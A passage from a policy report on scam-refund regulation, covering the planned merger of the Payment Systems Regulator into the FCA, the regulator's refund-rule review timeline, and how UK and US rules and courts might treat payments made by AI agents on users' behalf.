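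Ministers could make these changes by secondary legislation, without a new Act. A separate bill before Parliament would merge the Payment Systems Regulator into the FCA. The FCA would then oversee both refunds for scam victims and the conduct of payment firms, which should make it easier to close a gap between the two sets of rules.

The Payment Systems Regulator is reviewing its refund rule. According to its roadmap, the formal consultation in December 2026 will cover claims that firms cannot settle within 35 business days and how to treat returns that victims received from fake investments. It may also lead to clearer guidance on civil disputes and on how careful a victim must be. The regulator plans to announce its decision in May 2027 and bring in any changes within six months.

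The roadmap does not mention AI agents, but the guidance on care would be a natural place to address them. For example, the regulator could say whether an alert sent only to an agent counts as a warning to its user. The regulator also plans to publish a report on the platforms fraudsters used most in 2024 and 2025, and to consult on collecting this information every year. When it collects the information, it could also ask firms whether an AI agent made the payment.

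PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that US regulators are examining whether banks' terms treat users of AI agents unfairly. Federal banking agencies had kept such agents outside their guidance for much of the year, and state attorneys general have urged Congress to do the opposite, as Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

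No federal law fully settles how developers, businesses and users should divide the losses an agent causes. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. So an American court may have to interpret the banks' new terms before any regulator writes a rule about them.
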